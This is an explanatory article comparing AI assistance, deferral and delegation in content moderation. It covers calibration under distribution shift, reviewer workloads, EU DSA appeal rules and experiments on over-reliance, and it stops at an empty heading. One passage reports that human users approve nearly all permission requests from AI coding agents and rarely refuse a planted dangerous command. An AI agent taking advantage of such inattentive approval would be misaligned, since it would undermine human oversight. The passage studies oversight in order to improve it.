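# Human-AI collaboration under out-of-distribution errors: assistance, deferral and delegation compared

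## What are assistance, deferral and delegation, and what is an out-of-distribution error?

In human-AI collaboration, people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system share a task. In decision-making, this takes three main forms. Under assistance, the AI gives a prediction or other help, and a person makes the final decision on each case. Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Under delegation, a person lets the AI decide a case, or a class of cases, without reviewing each result.

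The choice between assistance, deferral and delegation matters most when there are too many cases for people to check and the AI is unreliable on some of them. Content moderation, the work of deciding which user posts a website keeps, hides or removes, is one example. Comments arrive in huge numbers, and the models that sort them were often trained on text from elsewhere, which can make them unreliable. A mistake on any single comment usually does limited harm.

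### How a moderation classifier works

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A moderation classifier scores a comment's text, usually between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the comment is more likely to be harmful. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for "toxicity". Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. One alternative is OpenAI's free moderation model, which returns a score for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or graphic violence, and an overall yes-or-no flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). General-purpose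 language models can do the same job when prompted for a label and a confidence level.

A score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold at which the system acts and an action for it to take, such as hiding the comment, showing it to fewer people or putting it in a moderator's queue. At Meta, according to *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. In its *Moderation* guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies and warns that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model.

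The threshold is a policy choice. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). With a higher threshold, filters remove fewer harmless posts but miss more harmful ones.

### Precision, recall, coverage and calibration

The table below uses invented counts. One classifier scores 10,000 comments from the site it was trained on and 10,000 from a new site. In each set, 1,000 comments are toxic, and the scores happen to fall into the same three bands.

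| Average score in the band | Comments in the band (each site) | Toxic, home site | Toxic, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 800 | 720 | 400 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | 540 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the threshold flags only the top band. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is then 90% on the home site (720 of 800). Recall, the share of toxic comments that the system flags, is 72% (720 of 1,000). On the new site, precision drops to 50% and recall to 40%.

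Coverage is how much of the relevant material a rule or system acts on. If the machine decides the top and bottom bands and people decide the middle one, the machine's coverage is 9,800 of 10,000 comments, or 98%. For a keyword rule, coverage is the number of comments it acts on, which a site can easily count. Recall is harder to measure because the site must estimate how many toxic comments the system missed.

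Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On the home site the classifier is perfectly calibrated: in the band that averages 0.90, 90% of comments are toxic, and the other two bands match as well. On the new site the same 0.90 goes with 50%. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which takes the gap in each band, weights it by the band's share of all cases and adds up the results:

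expected calibration error = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |actual share − average score|

This gives 0 for the home site and 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.072 for the new site. Half of the new site's total comes from the bottom band, where the gap is small but most of the comments fall.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can understate the damage. It is 96.4% on the home site and 90% on the new one, but a system that flagged nothing would also be right on 90%. Real data are even more imbalanced. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, using a sample of 540,000 that was representative of one day on Twitter and annotated by trained native speakers. No threshold on any classifier they tried gave both high precision and high recall.

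### Distribution shift

The new site in the table is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. An out-of-distribution error is a mistake a model makes on a case unlike its training data.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) produced a shift of this kind in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* by training classifiers on discussions between Wikipedia editors and running them on about a million comments from some 50 English-language news sites. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a standard model, it fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news sites. Accuracy misleadingly rose from 92% to 96%, because only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic,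 against 9.6% on Wikipedia.

The model's uncertainty also predicted its mistakes slightly less well, with the measure falling from 0.41 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect. Part of that drop may only be because mistakes were rarer on the news sites, which lowers this measure by itself.

Accuracy and confidence can fail together because both depend on which words and phrasings a classifier has learned to associate with toxic labels on one site. Elsewhere the topics, slang and deliberate misspellings differ, and some of those associations no longer hold. An unfamiliar comment that contains a familiar cue can then get a confident score that is wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues give the examples of insults that a group has reclaimed and posts that respond to abuse.

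Large language models also rely on surface cues. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but labelled it harmless once "they" replaced "you". Across 1.25 million news comments, Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

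A model's stated confidence does not reliably expose such mistakes. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four language models to label a hate-speech test set and state their confidence in each label. All four did well overall, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for 84% of its errors. For two of the others, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Neither study compared a model's training data with its test data, so neither shows which of these errors are out-of-distribution in the strict sense.

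Pall and Yadav (2026) tested both failures directly in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*. They trained four models on one collection of mental-health posts and tested them on posts from Reddit and Twitter. Expected calibration error rose from about 0.06 to about 0.2 on Reddit and 0.5 on Twitter, and the models' ability to tell the categories apart also fell steeply. These results probably overstate the effect of the change in text, because the Reddit and Twitter sets carried emotion labels that the study converted into mental-health labels (anger became stress, for instance), so the meaning of the labels changed too.

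*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image classifiers stayed well calibrated on images that differed from their training data, while older ones did not. A site that adopts a model therefore has to test both its accuracy and its calibration on the site's own comments.

Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish data uncertainty, which exists because reasonable raters disagree about a comment, from model uncertainty, which exists because the training data did not cover comments like it. A comment can have both, but more training data reduces only model uncertainty.

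### One comment, five designs

Suppose a gaming forum adopts a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions. Before a tournament, a member writes to a friend, "You absolute menace, I hope you lose every match tonight." The comment is banter and should stay up, though a stranger could mistake it for abuse. On Wikipedia, such wording mostly occurs in quarrels, and the classifier gives the comment an abuse score of 0.84. The forum receives 10,000 comments a day, and a moderator needs 30 seconds to review each one.

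Without AI, a moderator reads the comment, perhaps opens the thread, sees two friends joking and leaves the comment up. People do all their work at the time of the decision. At this volume, this takes about 83 hours a day, and the hours grow in proportion to the number of comments.

With assistance, the moderator sees the 0.84 score, perhaps with the words that drove it highlighted, and then decides what to do. They may overrule the score, or they may think they have missed something and hide the joke. Good assistance might cut the time per comment from 30 seconds to 20, but a person still handles every comment, so the hours rise in proportion to volume.

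Under deferral, the forum might let the system hide every comment that scores 0.95 or more, publish everything below 0.30 and send the rest to a moderator. This version is called selective automation, because theLM decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the uncertain ones. Researchers also use the term selective prediction when the AI withholds its output on the cases it passes on. The banter scores 0.84, so a moderator reviews it. People again do their work at the moment of decision, but only on the comments passed to them. If these are 2% of the total, the work takes an hour and forty minutes a day. It still grows with volume unless the forum caps the number of reviews, in which case the system decides a growing share. Whether a moderator sees a comment depends on its score. If the unfamiliar slang had pushed the joke's score to 0.97, the system would have hidden it and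 no moderator would have seen it.

In conditional delegation, moderators write rules before the system goes live that specify on which inputs the model's decisions take effect. To write them, they search the forum's own comments and look at how the model labels them. One rule might accept the model's decision on any comment that contains a certain slur. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of inputs a trustworthy region and tests whether people can identify in advance where a model can be trusted. The banter contains no slur, so its score of 0.84 has no effect, and the comment goes to the forum's chosen fallback, which may be manual review, a different model or no action. A careless rule, such as one covering every comment with the words "hope you lose", would have hidden it without a moderator reading it. Writing rules takes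 roughly the same effort for ten thousand comments as for ten million. Revising them as slang changes takes more work, and a fallback to manual review adds work that grows with the number of comments.

Full automation means delegating every comment to the system. With a threshold of 0.8, the system hides the joke, and nobody reviews it unless its author complains. People choose the model, test it and set the threshold, and after that they mainly handle appeals and spot checks. Large platforms are moving partly in this direction. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems have consistently beaten the existing ones in tests, while people still write the policies and make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account.

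Working systems often combine these designs. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes an example in Talk, a comment tool for news sites. When a comment scored above 0.8 on Perspective's scale, Talk warned its author and let them rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, Talk held it for a moderator, who saw the score. Handing the comment to a moderator is deferral, and showing the moderator the score is assistance.

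### Which way the words run

From here on, delegation means that people give decisions to the AI, and deferral means that the system gives decisions to people. In some papers, though, an AI "delegates" cases to a person, and in others a person "defers" to an AI by accepting its advice. Lai and colleagues use delegation to mean that people give decisions to the model, but they also apply the word to earlier systems that sort cases by predicted probability, a method usually classed as deferral. When reading an unfamiliar paper, it is safest to check who has the case first and who makes the final decision.

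Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. If a moderator judges 85 comments in 100 correctly and a model judges 90 correctly, together they must get more than 90 right. A joint result of 88 would improve on the moderator but fall short of complementarity. This standard is hard to meet. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

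Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. A moderator who hides the banter because the screen shows 0.84 is over-relying, and so is one who leaves up real abuse because the score is low. The opposite mistake, rejecting the AI's advice when it is right, also reduces accuracy. To avoid both, a person has to judge case by case whether the model is right, using a confidence score that may be wrong on unfamiliar material.

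## Why can people not decide every case?

A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each comment gets through 120 an hour, or 720 in a day with six productive hours. The gaming forum with 10,000 comments a day would need 14 moderators to read everything. A site with a million comments a day would need about 1,400.

| Comments reviewed per day | Seconds each | Reviewer-hours per day | People at six hours a day |
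|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 8,333 | 1,389 |
| 1,000,000 (with good assistance) | 20 | 5,556 | 926 |
| 20,000 (2% of the total) | 30 | 167 | 28 |

These headcounts assume that everyone works seven days a week. With five-day weeks, 1,389 people becomes about 1,940, and a second opinion on each comment would double that. If the site grows by half, the extra comments take up all the time that assistance saves. Reviewing 2% of comments takes only 28 people, but then the system has to pick the right 2%, and nobody reads the other 980,000.

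### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

A site that hires just enough people for its average day will still fall behind, because comments arrive in bursts. Utilisation is the share of their available time that reviewers spend reviewing. In the simplest queueing model, comments arrive at random, review times vary randomly around an average, and one moderator takes the comments in order. In that model:

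average time from arrival to decision = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 90% utilisation, with 30-second reviews, a comment gets its decision after five minutes on average. At 99%, it takes 50 minutes. An increase in arrivals of only 10%, from 108 an hour to about 119, takes the moderator from 90% to 99% utilisation.

The delay grows so fast because a moderator cannot save idle minutes for later. A burst of comments creates a backlog, and only spare time clears it. A moderator has six spare minutes an hour at 90% utilisation and 36 seconds at 99%. Above 100%, the backlog never clears. A site that receives 1.05 million comments a day and can review a million is 1.5 million behind after a month. A large team that shares one queue has shorter delays at the same utilisation, because somebody is usually about to become free, but its delays also climb steeply near 100%.

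Facebook's engineers had this problem even with thousands of reviewers. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator they built for it. Each "job" was one review task about one piece of content. User reports and classifier flags both created jobs, so a single post could generate several. The system sorted jobs into queues by attributes such as language and suspected violation. Reviewers could take only the jobs they had the skills for, so an idle reviewer who read only Polish could not help with a backlog in Arabic.

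In one of their examples, managers consider moving an extra queue to a review centre in Texas that has 1,660 reviewer-hours available. The move would raise the workload by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, and utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. In the simulation, the average time from a job's arrival to the final decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The simple formula predicts a rise of about eightfold, because spare time shrinks from 59 hours to 7.

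The formula was close in this case, but Makhijani and colleagues did not rely on such formulas because Facebook's system did not meet the formulas' assumptions. Arrivals and staffing changed over time, and there were not always enough reviewers for the incoming work. How much a delay mattered also depended on how many people would see the post and how harmful it was, which nobody knew until someone had reviewed it. The simulator instead replayed past jobs and reviewers' schedules under different conditions, so managers could see the effect of hiring or retraining people before committing to it.

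The simulator also compared rules for which job to review next. One rule ranked jobs by the estimated probability that they would escalate, plus a term that grew with time in the queue. With a heavier weight on time, fewer jobs missed their deadline, but the ones likely to escalate took longer. Another rule favoured posts about civic matters, health and COVID-19. Under it, reviewers covered more of the widely seen posts on those topics but fewer widely seen posts overall. Ranking changes which posts wait but adds no capacity, and under a strict ranking the lowest queue may get no reviewers.

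### Volumes and staffing in 2025 and 2026

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content were produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Reviewing even 100 billion at 30 seconds each would take about 1.5 million people. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators worldwide, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) explains that this mismatch is why nearly all platforms publish posts immediately and take some down later. Slow review therefore leaves harmful posts visible for longer.

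Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms must send users a "statement of reasons" when they remove, hide or demote content, and file a copy in a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, about 21 million a day. Platforms fully automated 43% of these decisions.

Most of those decisions are not about speech, however. In Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, an independent re-aggregation of the records, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of all statements and takes down hundreds of millions of product listings a month. The 43% is therefore a poor guide to how social media platforms work.

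TikTok reported removing about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). It reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024 but up 64 from its previous report. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to a separate Social Media Today article (2026).

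### What EU law requires of people

The DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) does not require a person to make the original decision, but a platform must tell the user if it used automated means (Article 17) and publish indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate (Article 15). If a user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The complaint rules do not apply to most small companies.

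Lawyers can read "supervision" to mean either that a person decides each complaint or that people oversee a system that decides them. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the second reading in their Verfassungsblog article. They point to the act's explanatory Recital 58, which describes the complaint-handling "systems", not the individual complaints, as "subject to human review". The first, stricter reading also has some support in the text, because Article 20 applies its supervision requirement to "the decisions" on complaints.

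Griffin and Stallman also argue that human review of every contested decision is "neither practical nor desirable". They note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's view that even the appealed fraction would overload any realistic workforce. They consider such review undesirable because moderators are often badly paid and have to meet quotas, and because people tend to trust the software whose decisions they check. More complaints per moderator would therefore mean more rubber-stamping. They doubt that having an overworked stranger glance at a post serves anyone's dignity. Instead, they would have experts study representative samples of decisions, and would keep thorough individual review for serious cases such as the loss of an account.

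Later figures weaken the argument that human review of every case is impractical. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in about two years, or about 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, ten times what this section usually allows, reviewing them would take about 3,100 people across all platforms, fewer than Meta alone employs for the EU. The real number would be higher, because appeals come in many languages and in surges, and users would appeal more if it were easier, but large companies could still hire enough people.

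Platforms reversed 30% of the appealed decisions. Dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025 on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These figures show that a second review changes many outcomes, but they are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. The Commission also does not separate reversals by people from reversals by software.

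The argument about desirability is stronger, because the quality of a human decision depends on the time and context available to the reviewer. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) gives the example of a news video of a Pakistani politician who called in parliament for the "hanging" of public officials, including himself. Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times. Two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions, and policy and subject experts had to decide the case. They found that the video broke no rule, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed when Meta referred the case to it. A platform can give this much attention to a few cases, but not to 226,000 a day.

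### Are the mistakes low-stakes?

Moderation produces a very large number of mistakes, even though each comment looks low-stakes on its own. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 36.5 million pieces on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram (Nightingale, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*). Together, that is more than 570,000 wrongful removals a day. If one in 10,000 of them mattered greatly to somebody, nearly 60 people a day would be seriously wronged.

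The same mistakes seem rarer as a share of content (less than one in 1,000 pieces) than as a share of removals (about one in ten). Precision has since changed little on Facebook, at around 91%, and risen on Instagram from over 87% to around 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

TikTok reports higher precision. According to Social Media Today, 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* puts total removals for the period at about 112 million. If the 97.6% applies to all the automated removals, TikTok still made about 2.5 million wrong removals in the EU.

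Automated mistakes also tend to repeat, because a faulty model makes the same error every time it meets the same kind of post, while a tired moderator's errors are scattered. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a single bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the company's wrongful removals. Other faults mainly affect one group of users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, cites leaked Meta documents in which algorithms meant to find terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. Those algorithms are several years old, but a good average over all languages could hide a similar failure today.

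At this volume, rare and unfamiliar comments also appear every day. Gillespie quotes a Twitter executive who said in 2014 that a one-in-a-million event happened there 500 times a day.

One error can matter a great deal to the person affected. The Oversight Board, an independent body of human-rights experts that reviews Meta's decisions, describes an example in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. A Brazilian Instagram user posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms to raise awareness. A nudity classifier removed the post, even though Meta's rules allowed nudity for that purpose and the image had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Someone who never saw the post might have missed a warning sign. Wrongful removals can also count as violations against an account, and because automated systems act so fast, the violations can add up until the platform disables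 the account.

Wrongly leaving a post up can be worse than wrongly removing one. Meta's systems left up a Polish post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves, because it expressed this through a picture of a striped curtain and a phrase about curtains that hang themselves.

The stakes therefore depend on the subject of a post and what the platform does about it, as well as how often the model is wrong. Closing an account that someone uses for work does much more harm than hiding a joke for an hour, even if the same classifier triggered both with the same confidence score. A platform can automate temporary hiding and still require a person to decide whether to close an account.

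### Does scale justify automation?

The workload arithmetic proves that people cannot read everything. Many companies conclude that machines should therefore decide, but Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar at Microsoft Research, argues that decisions about offence and meaning "should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be". In many cases there is no right answer except within a particular community that has argued about its standards, and those standards keep changing. Gillespie repeated the objection in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, writing that even if effective automation were possible, "it is not clear that we should" adopt it.

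One reply is that human review is worse than it sounds. As Gillespie also describes, moderators on large platforms often have a few seconds per complaint and see the post without its context. They are mostly contractors, and they seldom belong to the community they judge. Automation also spares some of them from viewing horrific material all day. EFF (2026) acknowledges this benefit but notes that the people who label training data see similar material. Another reply is that waiting for a person also harms people, because posts stay up in the meantime.

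These replies justify using machines to search, rank and act quickly on clear cases, but they do not show that a machine must always have the final word. Checking only the removals is a much smaller job than reading everything. Checking TikTok's 104 million EU removals in six months would take about 800 people at 30 seconds per removal, or 3,200 at two minutes, which may be more realistic for video. TikTok's current EU staff of 3,738 is large enough for either, though those people have other work to do. Checking YouTube's 1.16 billion comment removals in three months would take about 17,700 people even at 30 seconds each. So some platforms could afford a human check on every removal and choose not to have one, while for others it would be very expensive. Checking removals would also not catch harmful posts that the system missed.

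The Oversight Board accepts that automation is essential for detecting harmful posts at this volume, but says that relying on automation alone leads to excessive removals when the technology handles context poorly. Its breast cancer case suggests that a fix can require little reviewer time. After the Board's advice, Meta improved how Instagram recognises posts about breast cancer, and over 30 days in 2023 the system sent an additional 2,500 pieces of content to human reviewers instead of removing them. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 40 minutes a day. However, it is hard to know which posts need human review before somebody complains, and Meta made this fix only after a prominent case.

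EFF accepts that companies will use AI to moderate, but it asks for more. It recommends, among other things, that automated tools help human moderators rather than replace them, and that people decide all appeals promptly. If the first recommendation means a person on every decision, it is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above. The Commission's numbers suggest that the second is more achievable, though it conflicts with Griffin and Stallman's proposal to review samples.

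People could decide appeals where the consequences are serious, while samples could reveal patterns that no single appeal exposes. Appeals alone would not be enough, because many users never file one and nobody is notified when a system overlooks abuse. Vargas Penagos adds distribution shift as a technical reason to keep people involved. Human-rights bodies, including the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, have also called for human review to be available.

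### Permission requests from AI agents

As in moderation, the number of decisions overwhelms people who supervise AI coding agents. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before they run a command, which may mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code,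 so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic used the results to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

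## Do people catch an AI's errors on unfamiliar cases?

In assistance, a person makes every decision so that they can correct the model's errors. On an unfamiliar case, this works only if the person suspects that the model is wrong and knows the right answer. A moderator may not realise that a post uses slang that was missing from the classifier's training data, or may realise it and still misread the post.

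Most experiments on AI assistance cannot show whether people catch an AI's errors on unfamiliar cases. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train the model on one part, and test both people and the model on the rest. The test cases therefore resemble the training cases, and the model performs at its best. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) made what they call the first attempt to build distribution shift into such an experiment.

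### Young defendants and short biographies

Two of their three tasks used records of American defendants. In the first, based on a US Justice Department dataset called ICPSR, participants saw seven facts about a defendant, such as age, prior arrests and type of offence, and predicted whether the defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial. In the second, based on the COMPAS dataset, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, called BIOS, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

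To create unfamiliar cases, Liu, Lai and Tan trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, then tested it on younger ones as well. For COMPAS the cut-off was 26. For BIOS they trained on biographies of at least 281 characters and used shorter ones as the unfamiliar cases. They deliberately chose cut-offs that caused a large drop in the models' accuracy. The models were linear classifiers, which add up a fixed weight for each word or attribute and are far simpler than today's language models.

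Each task had 1,296 participants, all US crowdworkers, split into six equal groups. After a few training examples, every participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help from the AI. The other five saw the model's predictions and explanations during training, and three of them also saw predictions while judging the test cases. The table gives the accuracy of the group without AI and of the model on the same cases.

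| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone | People minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| ICPSR | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| COMPAS | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| BIOS | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| BIOS | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

People assisted by the AI were never significantly more accurate than the model alone. On familiar cases, every group in every task was significantly less accurate than the model. On unfamiliar biographies, every group was also less accurate. On unfamiliar defendants, some groups scored slightly above the model, but not significantly. In ICPSR, the group with the largest advantage over the model had explored it during training and then judged the test cases without seeing its predictions.

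Liu and colleagues emphasise that the performance gap between human-AI teams and the model was smaller on unfamiliar cases. This is weak evidence for assistance, because the gap also shrank for people who had no AI. It shrank mainly because the model got worse. In ICPSR, the model's performance fell by 13.4 percentage points on unfamiliar defendants, while that of unassisted people fell by only 5.

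Comparing the accuracy of people who saw predictions with that of people who did not is a better test of assistance. In the biography task, people who saw predictions were usually more accurate, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. In the two defendant tasks, no group was significantly more or less accurate than any other. However, the participants were crowdworkers rather than judges, and guessing would have produced 50% accuracy in both defendant tasks, so they had little knowledge of their own with which to correct the model.

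### Beating the model while following its errors

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong prediction and overruling a right one, so Liu and colleagues also measured agreement with right and wrong predictions separately. In ICPSR, people agreed with wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar (young) defendants than on familiar ones. The same drop occurred in the group that never saw a prediction and could "agree" only by reaching the same answer independently. Part of the drop therefore comes from the model making mistakes that people would not have made on their own, rather than from people catching its errors.

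Comparing people who saw the model's predictions with people who did not, on the same kind of case, isolates reliance. On unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, people who saw the predictions generally agreed with the wrong ones more often than people who did not see them. They over-relied on the model under distribution shift, even in the tasks where they roughly matched its accuracy.

A team can even beat the model while its members over-rely on it. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the right one, so:

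team accuracy = (share of predictions that are right × how often people accept those) + (share that are wrong × how often people reject those)

In the invented example below, people accept 80% of right predictions and reject 30% of wrong ones, whether the cases are familiar or not.

| | 1,000 familiar cases | 1,000 unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 700 | 550 |
| Right predictions that people accept | 560 | 440 |
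| Wrong predictions that people reject | 90 | 135 |
| Team right | 650 | 575 |
| Team minus model | −50 | +25 |

The team makes 50 fewer correct decisions than the model on familiar cases but 25 more on unfamiliar ones, although people are no better at spotting errors. The unfamiliar cases contain more model errors to correct and fewer right predictions to overrule. People still follow the model on 315 of its 450 mistakes there.

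Suppose that, without the AI, they would have given the same wrong answer on only 225 of those 450 cases. Seeing the predictions then led them into 90 extra mistakes. If they would also have got 330 of the other 550 cases right, their unaided total would be 555. The team's 575 is better than either the people or the model alone, so it counts as complementarity. Tracking only overall accuracy would show the site an improvement but hide the 90 cases its moderators would have got right without seeing the score.

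*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), another randomised experiment, found that participants relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases than on familiar ones, the reverse of what safe assistance requires.

Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with the model about ten points less often on unfamiliar cases when judging defendants. But when judging biographies, they agreed slightly more often on unfamiliar cases, usually by less than two points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar biographies, which were shorter, gave people too little text to feel sure, so they turned to the model. If so, people's loss of confidence was misplaced, because unassisted people did better on the short biographies than on the long ones.

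That explanation would also fit Chiang and Yin's result. People who feel unsure have a reason to follow advice, and cases unfamiliar to the model may be hard for the person too. Reliance would then depend on the person's confidence, which may have little to do with the model's reliability on that case. Unfamiliar cases can also be hard to recognise. A 22-year-old defendant, for example, does not look unusual to anyone who has not seen the training data. Liu and colleagues propose telling users how similar each case is to that data.

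### Do explanations expose the mistakes?

Liu and colleagues had hoped that people would spot more errors if they could test the model with different inputs. In their interactive version, participants could change a defendant's age or record with sliders, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. The fixed version only coloured the attributes or words that mattered most to the prediction.

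Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any task or make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the ICPSR task, the group that had them throughout accepted wrong predictions most often. Participants with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. Yet they were more likely to call the assistance useful in both defendant tasks, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether an explanation works.

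Pilot interviews with 15 students suggest one reason. Participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation clashed with their intuition. One asked why the model associated violent offences with keeping to the terms of release, which seemed backwards. The pattern may well be real, since people facing serious charges have more to lose by breaking the terms. People who judge a prediction by whether its explanation sounds sensible can therefore overrule a correct answer, or accept a wrong one with a familiar explanation.

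Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlighted words in content moderation. They had 54 people rate each of 96 comments from discussions between Wikipedia editors. Another 480 crowdworkers then predicted what share of those raters had called the comment toxic, choosing from four equal ranges. Some saw a classifier's prediction, some saw the words and phrases behind it highlighted, some saw both, and some saw neither.

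Carton and colleagues chose many comments that their classifier got wrong, reasoning that if a model is more accurate than people, an explanation can raise people's accuracy merely by persuading them to agree with the model. The classifier was right on 86% of the full dataset but on only 37.5% of the comments in the experiment. This drop came from how the comments were selected, not from distribution shift.

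| Help shown | Accuracy | Agreement with model | Toxicity underestimated | Toxicity overestimated | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model about ten points more often, and adding highlights did not help them choose which predictions to reject. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, so it could have missed a smaller one. Highlighting only the most toxic passage or only toxic keywords did no better.

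Highlights did change which mistakes people made. Participants who saw them without a prediction underestimated toxicity significantly more often than those who had no help. This is probably because the classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so the toxic comments it missed looked harmless too. Among people who saw predictions, highlights saved about two seconds per comment, which is useful for a busy site, but they did not improve accuracy or protect against the model's errors.

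Written explanations may help more than highlights. *BiasX* (2023) found, in an experiment with more than 450 participants, that free-text explanations helped people detect subtly toxic posts. A written explanation can state an implication the moderator missed, while a highlight only marks words already on the screen. The posts varied in difficulty, but the experiment did not compare familiar posts with out-of-distribution ones.

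### Nurses and medical students with misleading AI

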